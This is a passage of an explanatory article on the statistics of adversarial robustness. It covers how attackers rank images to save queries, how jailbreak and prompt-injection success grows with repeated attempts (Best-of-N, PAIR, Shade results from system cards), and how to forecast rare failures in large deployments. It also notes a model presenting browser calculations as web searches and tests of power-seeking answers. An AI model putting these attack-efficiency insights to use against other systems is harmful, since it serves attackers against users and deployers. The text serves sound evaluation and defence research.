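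How easily an image can be attacked depends partly on the image itself. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) measured the smallest change to each image that would alter a model's label. Different attack methods ranked the images in almost the same order. They also trained a detector on three models and used it to predict which images would be easy to attack on a fourth. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) found that some images never became adversarial in their experiments, while others needed only a small change. Images tended to be easy to attack when the model scored its second-choice label almost as high as its first.

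An attacker can use such clues to decide which images to attack. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) tests this for an attacker who can send images to a model and see its scores but has no copy of it. Every query takes time, may cost money and increases the risk of detection. The attacker has a pool of images that the model classifies correctly and wants as many successes as possible from a limited number of queries. The attack has two phases.

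1. The attacker first builds an adversarial version of each image using other models that do the same job. They rank these by how many of the other models each one fools and how few steps it took, then send each to the target model once, in that order. Some work immediately.
2. The attacker ranks the remaining images by the scores that came back, and runs a longer attack on each in turn, starting from the version that failed.

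The ranking in the second phase uses the gap

log(score of the correct label) − log(highest score of any other label).

The gap is 0.22 if the model gives the correct label 50% and the runner-up 40%, and 2.89 if the scores are 90% and 5%. The attacker tries the image with the smallest gap first. When the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the gap instead measures how far that label trails the leading one.

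### Hindsight and prediction

Suya and colleagues first measured how many queries a perfect ranking would save. In their ImageNet test, the attacker had to make the model choose one particular wrong label for each of 100 images. The attack needed an average of 14,828 queries per image, but only 1,522 for the easiest tenth. An attacker who knew which images these were could get ten successes with about a tenth of the usual queries. On a CIFAR-10 model without defences, the average fell by a larger proportion, from 933 queries to 51.

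The experimenters got those savings only because they ranked the images after attacking them all. A real attacker has to predict the order. Suya and colleagues tested this with 1,000 images on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attack. The first phase succeeded on about 101 images. Ten more successes took 26,336 queries in random order, 3,465 when the attacker ranked the images using only other models, and 1,248 when the ranking used the target's own scores.

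Predicting which images are easy to attack can also fail. Suya and colleagues tried a simpler attack on ImageNet that skipped the first phase and ranked the original photographs by the target model's scores. The first success took 32,490 queries on average, compared with 22,178 in random order. They suspect that the model had fitted natural photographs so closely that its scores for them were a poor guide to how hard they were to attack. With both phases, the first success took 28 queries. The number of queries an attacker saves therefore depends on how well the attacker can rank the images, as well as on how much the images differ in difficulty.

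Doldo and colleagues write that testers can't know in advance whether an attack will work on a given image. They propose detecting failure early, while the attack is running. With a fixed step size, PGD often cycles through the same few altered images when it can't find one that fools the model. Once it returns to an image it has already tried, it will repeat the same steps forever, so the tester can stop. Stopping at that point cut the computation by up to 96% without changing the result. An attacker with a copy of the model could use the same check to give up on hard images.

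More recent work suggests that an attacker can often predict how difficult an attack will be, at least with a copy of the model. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, studied attacks that make a detector overlook pedestrians in street scenes. For each person in the picture, they calculated how far the detector's confidence was above its threshold (the margin) and how quickly an attack would reduce it. They divided the margin by this rate to get a rough distance to the threshold, then refined it to account for changes in the rate. If the margin is 1.2 and falls by 0.4 for each unit of change, the rough distance is 3.

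The attack succeeds if the detector misses any one person, so Xu and colleagues scored each picture by the person with the shortest distance. A street scene with several pedestrians is thus a small population of targets.

They compared these predictions with the number of steps each attack took, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For PGD, the correlation was 0.975 on one set of street scenes and 0.922 on another. For TOG, it was 0.607 and 0.701. Pictures that were hard for one attack also tended to be hard for the other. The hardest fifth for PGD and the hardest fifth for TOG shared 71% of their pictures on the first set and 80% on the second, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

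Xu and colleagues then used the predictions to give hard pictures more steps and easy ones fewer. For the same success rate, this saved about 11 steps per picture in the best of four tests and about two in each of the others. The savings are modest because this attacker wants to break as many pictures as possible and must eventually attack the hard ones too. An attacker who needs only a few successes could skip the hard pictures, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that case.

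### The curve of cost against share broken

Suya and colleagues' figures for the robust CIFAR-10 model can be used to make a rough equivalent of Bonneau's password table for images. They show the total number of queries that the simpler attack, without the first phase, needed to break a given share of the 1,000 images. The attack gave up on an image after 4,000 queries. The last row is an estimate from the overall totals.

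| Share of images broken | Best order, known only in hindsight | Order predicted from the model's scores | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 | 1,070 | 25,005 |
| 2% | 119 | 1,170 | 51,325 |
| 5% | 581 | 1,765 | 130,284 |
| 10% | 2,002 | 3,502 | 261,883 |
| 64% (all that the attack could break) | about 270,000 | at most 1.7 million | about 1.7 million |

If the number of queries were plotted against the share of images broken, the hindsight curve would stay close to zero at first and then climb steeply. The ten easiest images take an average of 3.4 queries each to break, and breaking ten times as many images takes 59 times as many queries.

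The predicted order is better than the first row suggests, because 1,000 of the 1,070 queries come from ranking the images, which requires sending each one to the model once. After that, the first ten successes take about 70 queries, compared with 34 in the best possible order, and the first hundred take about 2,500, compared with 2,002. An attacker with a good ranking can therefore come close to the hindsight curve after the ranking queries.

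The advantage shrinks for an attacker who wants every image that can be broken. About 36% of the images survived all 4,000 queries, and these images accounted for roughly 84% of all queries in the experiment. An attacker who wants the last few successes has to make many of those queries too, because they can't be sure which of the remaining images will never break.

A conventional report would give only the robust accuracy on these images, about 36%. Two models can have the same robust accuracy and very different curves. Suppose an attacker can break 30 of 100 images on each of two models. On model A, each of the 30 takes 1,000 queries. On model B, ten take 10 queries each, ten take 100 each and ten take 2,890 each. The average number of queries per broken image is 1,000 on both models.

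| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to break the easiest image | 1,000 | 10 |
| Queries to break the easiest ten | 10,000 | 100 |
| Queries to break all thirty | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Robust accuracy with at most 500 queries per image | 100% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy with at most 1,000 queries per image | 70% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy with at most 3,000 queries per image | 70% | 70% |

A tester who allows 1,000 queries per image would call model B more robust, although an attacker who needs only one success can get it with a hundredth of the work required on model A. The scaling factor that Auerbach and colleagues use for keys would also be misleading. Breaking all thirty images takes 30 times as much work as breaking one on model A and 3,000 times as much on model B, but model B's factor is higher only because its easiest image is so easy to break.

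The rankings of real models shift in a similar way when testers vary how much an attacker may change each image instead of the number of queries. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plotted the share of images that a model still classifies correctly as the allowed change grows. Nearly every model's rank changed when they moved away from the standard size. For one way of measuring the size of the change, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. They note that guidelines have long recommended publishing the whole curve, but the main benchmarks still report one point on it. They propose ranking models by how far each one's curve falls below the best result that any tested model achieves at each size.

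*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) covers 42 image models and describes an early measurement that indicates which ones will do much worse when the attack runs for more steps. This could help testers who can't run a long attack on every model.

Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how many harmful changes exist around each image. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful changes around every image. Its robust accuracy would still be 0%, because one remaining change per image is enough. An attacker who searches at random would need about a hundred times as many tries, and a curve of attack success against number of tries would show this increase. An attacker who can follow the model's gradients might go almost straight to one of the remaining changes. Olivier and Raj also examined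 defences that strong attacks had already beaten, and found that most hadn't reduced the number of harmful changes at all.

A better attack can lower a measured curve of attack effort, just as it can lower measured robust accuracy. The password curve is more dependable because it assumes an attacker who already makes the best possible guesses. Nobody has shown that any attack on images is the best possible, so even the hindsight curve gives only an upper limit on the effort a better attacker would need.

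The number of queries needed for a first success also depends on how many images the attacker has. On the robust CIFAR-10 model, the easiest 1% of images took an average of 3.4 queries each. An attacker with ten randomly drawn images has about a 10% chance of having at least one from that 1%. With 300 images, the chance is 95%.

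## Many attempts at one request, and one attempt at many

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a harmful request that a chatbot refuses once may succeed when somebody sends it again. An attacker who can make a hundred attempts could send one request a hundred times, or send a hundred different requests once each. These two approaches can have very different chances of success.

Testers measure the effect of repeated attempts with attack success rate (ASR) at k, the share of requests on which an attack succeeds at least once within k attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that this share rises with k even if the attack gets no better. An attack that works on a request 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

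### Two ways to use a hundred attempts

Let pᵢ be the chance that a single attempt breaks request i, and let p̄ be the average of these chances over all requests. If attempts are independent, k attempts at request i all fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is then

k attempts at one random request: average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ,

one attempt at each of k random requests: 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ.

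The upper formula is ASR at k. The lower one always gives a chance of success at least as high, by Jensen's inequality. On a curve that bends upwards, the average height of several points is at least the height of the curve at their average position. The curve of (1 − p)ᵏ against p bends upwards, so the average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ is at least (1 − p̄)ᵏ. An attacker who keeps trying one random request is therefore at least as likely to fail every time as one who spreads the attempts across requests. The chances are equal only if k is 1 or every request is equally easy to break.

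Suppose 10% of requests have a 10% chance of breaking on each attempt, and the rest never break. If an attacker makes a hundred attempts at one random request, the chance of at least one success is about 10%, because the attacker almost always succeeds if the request is breakable and never does otherwise. If the attacker instead makes one attempt at each of a hundred random requests, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

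Both attackers get one success on average. The one who keeps trying a single request gets about ten successes a tenth of the time and none otherwise, and the successes after the first add little. Each failure makes it more likely that the request is unbreakable. After ten failures, the chance that it is breakable has fallen from 10% to 3.7%, so the next attempt has only a 0.37% chance of working, compared with 1% for a new request. An attacker who doesn't care which request succeeds should therefore switch to a new one after every failure, like an attacker who tries the most common password once on each of a thousand accounts.

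The table below compares three models, each with a single-attempt ASR of 1%. In every column, the attacker makes a hundred attempts.

| How the model's failures are spread | 100 attempts at one random request | 10 attempts at each of 10 | One attempt at each of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request breaks 1% of the time | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 10% of requests break 10% of the time | 10% | 49% | 63% |
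| 1% of requests break every time | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The model in the last row has by far the lowest ASR at 100, and it is probably the safest against an attacker who needs an answer to one particular question. But an attacker who can use any harmful answer has the same 63% chance of success against all three models, so a low ASR at 100 doesn't show that a model is safe from that attacker.

The comparison assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers can learn from a refusal. In an attack called PAIR, a second model rewrites the prompt after each failure. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested PAIR on 100 requests to Mistral-7B, a small open model. With one set of instructions, PAIR succeeded on 24% of the requests within one round, 47% within two and 69% within three. Independent attempts that each worked 24% of the time on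 average could reach at most 42% within two rounds and 56% within three. An attacker who improves this quickly has good reason to keep trying the same request.

### Why ASR at k grows slowly

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues introduced Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes small random changes to a harmful request, such as altering its capitalisation, and resubmits it until a version works. They found that the success rate followed a power law:

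−log(ASR at k) ≈ a·k⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and on whether the request is text, an image or audio. If b is about 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves −log(ASR), which is the same as taking the square root of the ASR. A model with an ASR of 5% at one attempt would then have about 22% at ten attempts, 47% at a hundred and 69% at a thousand.

This was puzzling, because the chance that every attempt at a single request fails falls much faster than that. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts all fail 60% of the time, but a hundred all fail only 0.6% of the time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this exponential fall for each of 159 harmful requests in the data from Hughes and colleagues. They traced the slower growth of the average success rate to differences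 between requests.

After k attempts, an attacker has succeeded on nearly all requests with a per-attempt success rate well above 1/k and on almost none with a rate well below it. The share of requests on which every attempt has failed is therefore roughly the share with rates below 1/k. If many requests have very low rates, making ten times as many attempts succeeds on only some of them, so the average success rate grows slowly even though the chance that every attempt fails on a given request falls exponentially with k.

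Schaeffer and colleagues proved an exact version of this. If the density of requests with success rate p is close to C·pᵇ⁻¹ when p is near zero, then for large k

−log(ASR at k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k⁻ᵇ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. Under mild conditions the converse holds too, so a power law in k implies that the lowest success rates are distributed in this way. The simplest case has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes b equal to 1. The average chance of surviving k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), or 1% after 99 attempts.

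This also explained why Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception, with an attack success rate that had risen faster than any power law. Every request succeeded against it within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running thousands of attempts on every request is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, showed how to predict the results from a smaller test. They assume that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large k, this gives

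ASR at k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·k⁻ᵅ.

The parameter α determines how fast the risk grows. When α is small, many requests have success rates close to zero, so extra attempts raise the risk only slowly. A tester makes perhaps 100 attempts at each request, counts the successes, fits α and β to the counts, and puts a larger k into the formula.

Feng and colleagues usually got better predictions from a version that starts from the measured result after n attempts:

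share surviving k attempts ≈ share surviving n attempts × (n/k)ᵅ.

With 100 attempts per request, this predicted ASR at 1,000 to within two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

The values α = 0.4 and β = 4, used in a simulation, show how much the spread matters. They give an average success rate of 9.1% per attempt.

| Attempts per request | ASR under the Beta model | ASR if every request broke 9.1% of the time |
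|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |

Because α differs between attacks, the more successful attack after one attempt may be the less successful one after fifteen. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random changes to the text worked less often on the first attempt than prompts from a model trained to write jailbreaks, but had overtaken them by the fifteenth. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack led another by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 responses per request, but trailed by 50 when both were limited to five. With the lower limit, the researchers also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole change.

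### The hardest requests

Any prediction for large k depends on the requests with the lowest success rates, which are the hardest to measure. If a tester makes 100 attempts at a request and all of them fail, the request's success rate could be one in 200, one in a million or zero. The Beta model replaces the missing measurements with an assumption about the shape of the distribution of success rates.

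Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, borrows a different assumption from the physics of particles escaping from traps. Each request has a barrier, and the request's success rate falls exponentially with the barrier's height. If barrier heights follow a bell curve across requests, the success rates have a log-normal distribution. Extremely low rates are then rarer than in a Beta distribution, and ASR doesn't follow a true power law, because the exponent slowly increases with the number of attempts.

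Biroli's formula, fitted to the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gives the share of requests still unbroken as about 37% after 100 attempts, 7% after 1,000 and 0.4% after 10,000. The first tenfold increase in attempts divides this share by about five and the second by about seventeen. A power law would divide it by the same number each time, so a tester who measured only the first increase and assumed a power law would underestimate the attacker's success at 10,000 attempts.

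In Biroli's experiments, a statistical model fitted to no more than 100 altered versions of each request predicted the results for 10,000. The experiments covered five open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Most used an attack that adds random noise to a model's internal representation of the request, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. Biroli found the same pattern with changes to the text itself, but hasn't shown that it holds for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

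Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli thinks this may result from testing a limited number of requests. Once only the few hardest requests are left, the average has to follow their individual exponential curves, as it did for Llama 3 8B.

Both the Beta and the log-normal model imply that every request breaks eventually, which may be false. In the example where 90% of requests never break, ASR stays at 10% however long the attacker continues. A Beta distribution with the same average and variance predicts 22% at 100 attempts and 50% at 10,000. When requests fall into two such groups, a smooth curve fitted to all of them can greatly overestimate the risk. Feng and colleagues say that α and β describe a particular combination of requests, attack, model and judge, so a tester who changes any of these has to refit α and β.

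### Results by number of attempts

Developers seldom publish results for different numbers of attempts. When VentureBeat compared the security figures of three developers, only one had published such results. Anthropic has published them for several models. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it reported that prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

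If every test scenario had broken on 4.7% of attempts, ten attempts would have succeeded at least once 38% of the time, and a hundred attempts 99% of the time. The measured figure for ten attempts is close to this prediction, but 37% of scenarios survived a hundred attempts, which a scenario with a 4.7% success rate would do less than 1% of the time. Many scenarios must therefore have been far harder to break than the average. An attacker who makes one attempt at each of a hundred randomly chosen scenarios still has a 99% chance of breaking at least one, so the 63% measured for a hundred attempts at a single scenario greatly understates the risk from that attacker.

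Anthropic now uses a newer benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, built from attacks that people submitted in public competitions. In each scenario, an AI agent working on a realistic task comes across a hidden instruction to do something harmful, such as leaking private data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the results below. The figures in brackets are calculated from the single-attempt rate as if all scenarios were equally easy to break.

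| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% (0.7%) | 1.0% (1.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% (3.9%) | 4.8% (5.8%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% (5.8%) | 6.5% (8.6%) |

The bracketed figures for Fable 5.1 use a more precise rate of 0.07%, from five successes in 7,124 runs, though five successes are very few to base a rate on. Its results match the prediction, but its scenarios aren't necessarily equally hard. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent was operating a computer through its screen and 0.0% of the time when it was using software tools. Differences like these barely affect the total while successes are rare, because k attempts at a very low rate p succeed at least once with probability close to k·p, and the average of k·p depends only on the average rate. The curve flattens only once attackers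 have succeeded in most of the weakest scenarios, so results at 15 attempts are a poor guide to results at 100.

For some other models, the flattening starts early. Anthropic reported in its earlier system card for Opus 5 that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. If all the scenarios had been equally breakable, the success rate within 15 attempts would have been 38%.

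### Why one model has two figures

The earlier card reported a success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts, while the September card reported 4.8%. Between the two, Anthropic increased the number of scenarios from 28 to 37 and the number of attacks from 1,130 to 1,804. It also began testing its models with the classifiers that pass some requests, mostly about cybersecurity or biology, to an older model. Anthropic didn't say how much each change contributed to the difference.

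The new attacks seem the more likely cause. For Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded no more often when the older model answered than when the newer one did. However, Claude Opus 4.8 is the model that usually takes over, and the original attacks had a 5.5% success rate against it within 15 attempts, compared with 2.0% against Opus 5. Passing requests to it could therefore have raised the figure.

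Whatever the cause, both figures are correctly labelled as ASR at 15 for Opus 5, but they refer to different populations of scenarios and attacks, and to different combinations of models. On the same test, Fable 5.1 reduces the attacker's chances by almost four-fifths compared with Opus 5, but someone comparing its 1.0% with the 2.0% would conclude that it only halves them.

### Attempts and scenarios

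Anthropic also tests its models against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the same scenarios it will later attack. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario, and Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. These are the results for a stronger version of Shade attacking Claude as it writes code. The safeguards are probes that look for injected instructions in the material the model reads.

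| Model, with extended reasoning | Attempts that succeed, no safeguards | Attempts that succeed, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The safeguards stop more than three-quarters of the successful attempts on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but they fully protect only two additional scenarios on one model and none on the other. They therefore help a lot against an attacker who gets one attempt but very little against one who gets 200. Defences against jailbreaks can have the same weakness. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that stopped 99.8% of individual attempts on a model but failed on 12 of 100 requests within 100 tries. Another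 defence stopped only 95.6% of attempts but failed on ten requests.

The two measures can rank models differently. When Shade attacked agents operating a computer, it succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 on Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 was safer per attempt. But the two successes on Fable 5.1 came in different scenarios, while all five on Opus 5 came in the same one, so Opus 5 was safer per scenario. Anthropic considers the difference per attempt too small to distinguish from chance, and a difference of one scenario out of 14 is also inconclusive.

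Anthropic describes this test as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to break, and repeated attempts raise their risk of detection. That risk is another reason to spread attempts across many targets, so that each target receives only one.

### Trying different versions of an attack

Repeating one attack can miss requests that a variant would break. Maple and colleagues propose reporting union coverage, the share of requests that at least one tested version of an attack breaks. They ran PAIR on Mistral-7B with three sets of instructions for the model that rewrites the prompts. After three rounds, the best single version had broken 69% of requests and the three together 88%.

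A second attack, which teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code, varied much more. Across 36 versions, its average ASR on Mistral-7B was 16% and its best was 81%, but at least one version succeeded on each of the 100 requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version succeeded on 17% of requests, while at least one of the 36 succeeded on 43%. A developer who tested only the published version of an attack could therefore greatly underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

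However, trying 36 versions also means making 36 attempts at each request. Maple and colleagues would probably have seen some of the increase if they had repeated the best version 36 times. To find out how much the variety adds, a tester would have to compare union coverage with ASR at 36 for that version.

### When the judge makes mistakes

More attempts also make it more likely that the judge will wrongly mark a response as harmful. Suppose a judge does this for 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent. After 100 attempts at each request, about 63% of requests will appear to have broken, even if the model refused every time. Such mistakes matter most for the hardest requests, because a request that never breaks looks like one with a success rate of 1%. They can therefore distort the part of the distribution that determines ASR at large k.

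Results can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without any jailbreak, and none succeeded in their baseline test. When they collected 100 responses to each request, a judge that only checks for stock refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. The share fell to half when the judge was a language model that also considered how specific and convincing the answers were. Some of the responses were incoherent or irrelevant. They recommend checking a judge on the whole procedure, including the selection of the best response from many, because its error rate on single responses can be misleading.

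Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter measure that counts a jailbreak as successful only if it is rated harmful in all k evaluations. In their tests, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points as k rose from 1 to 10. The rate didn't fall when they removed the randomness from the judge's decisions, so they concluded that the judge alone had caused the drop. The size of the drop is uncertain because they tested only ten requests.

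A similar measure for attacks is the share of requests on which all k separate attempts succeed. It suits an attacker who will get only one chance at a victim and wants a reliable method. For the three models with a single-attempt ASR of 1%, this share at k = 10 is practically zero for the first two and 1% for the third. The third model looked safest by ASR at 100, but it is the only one of the three with requests that this attacker can reliably break.

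## Forecasting the worst failure in a large deployment

Testers can attack a model hundreds or thousands of times before its release, but users may then send it billions of queries. Few of those users are attackers, but with so many queries even a very rare failure can happen repeatedly. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot for which one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make it comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred.

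### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails on a share p of queries, and a tester runs n independent queries from the same source. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when n·p is about 3. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about

3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples of more than 30. If none of 300 patients has a bad reaction to a drug, up to 1% of all patients might still have one.

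The table applies the rule to a chatbot. The last two columns give the average number of failures if the true rate equals the upper limit.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures in a million queries | Failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3 | 3,000 |

A tester who wants 95% confidence that a million queries will cause less than one failure on average needs three million tests without a failure, more than the deployment itself will handle. This holds even if the true failure rate is far lower, or zero.

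OpenAI tests new models by having them write the next reply in recent conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also looked for new kinds of misaligned behaviour in about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 after its release, and found none. They could rule out only kinds that occur in at least 0.00286% of replies. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004%. Their limit is higher because they assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds. A misbehaviour just below their limit could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

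The replayed conversations gave useful forecasts for known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

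Measuring a rare failure rate precisely takes even more tests than ruling one out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculated that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs. They also found that failures cluster. When the small model gpt-oss-20b answered variants of one maths problem, 82% of its errors were on variants containing the fraction 2/7. By testing failure-prone variants more often and correcting the estimate for this, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs. However, their method needs some failures to identify which variants are failure-prone, so it can't begin if every test passes.

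### Elicitation probability

A test that finds no failures can still contain information about risk, because some of its queries may have come closer to causing a failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. Its basic measure is a query's elicitation probability, p(x), the chance that a response to query x shows the behaviour in question. This is the same quantity as the chance that a single attempt breaks a request. Two queries that a model refused once each may have elicitation probabilities of one in fifty and one in a billion.

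Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries:

worst-query risk = the largest of p(x₁), …, p(xₙ),

behaviour frequency = share of queries with p(x) above a threshold τ,

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x₁))·(1 − p(x₂))·…·(1 − p(xₙ)).

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. The three measures can differ greatly, as two imaginary deployments of a million queries show.

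| | Every query fails one time in a million | One query fails 90% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.0001% | 90% |
| Behaviour frequency, with τ = 50% | 0 | one in a million |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 90% |

In the first deployment, a failure is likely even though no query is dangerous by itself. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments. The second deployment has a query that somebody could reuse with a good chance of success.

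### Extending a straight line

These measures depend mostly on the riskiest queries, which a small test is unlikely to include. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The worst of n queries then has an elicitation probability of roughly Q(n). A tester with 1,000 queries can estimate Q(100) directly, but has to extrapolate to get Q(100,000).

Jones and colleagues extrapolate with extreme value theory, the statistics of the highest or lowest of many measurements. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent measurements follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual measurements. If that type is the Gumbel distribution, the share S of measurements above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so a graph of log S against the level is nearly a straight line.

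The forecast has five steps.

1. Measure p for each of m test queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and separates very small probabilities from one another.
2. Rank the scores. About i/(m + 1) of all queries should score above the i-th highest.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score that one query in n exceeds, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
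5. Convert this score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

On a straight line, −log p is divided by the same number every time n grows tenfold, so −log p follows a power law in n, like the one for repeated attempts. If that number is 2, each tenfold increase in n replaces p with its square root. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The line then predicts at least 1% for one query in 10,000, 10% for one in 100,000 and 32% for one in a million. A test that ran 1,000 of these queries once each would almost certainly find no failures.

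The theory doesn't guarantee a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type partly by analogy with how a model's errors decrease as more computing power is used in training. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the line bends for many common distributions, including the normal distribution. A bend too slight to notice among ten scores can cause a large error in a long extrapolation.

### Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries

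Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the target would produce one specific harmful sentence, or a keyword in it. The researchers could calculate this without sampling responses.

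They split the queries into test and deployment sets, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 test queries, and compared these with the true worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. Their baseline was a normal distribution fitted to all the test scores, which is equivalent to a log-normal distribution for −log p. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into multiplicative factors. The aggregate-risk forecasts used 1,000 queries to predict the risk for up to 500,000.

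| Measure | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of 50 | factor of 240 |
| Behaviour frequency | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

The log-normal method did worst on behaviour frequency because a moderate error in the elicitation probability of the riskiest queries causes a huge error in how many queries pass the threshold.

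Of the straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk, 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Given the overall average error, the other 28% of all forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Most of these errors concern tiny probabilities, since the chance of one exact sentence is usually very small, and in absolute terms the average error was under two percentage points. The straight-line forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal one. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

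In a smaller experiment closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when using the highest value in the test set. In some cases, a deployment query produced the keyword more than half the time even though no test query did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of these cases.

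They also forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before users write to it. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 1.15 on average, compared with 1.3 for the log-normal method. Nobody was attacking the model in this test, but its answers to artificial questions may not match its behavior in practice.

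### Measuring the probabilities themselves

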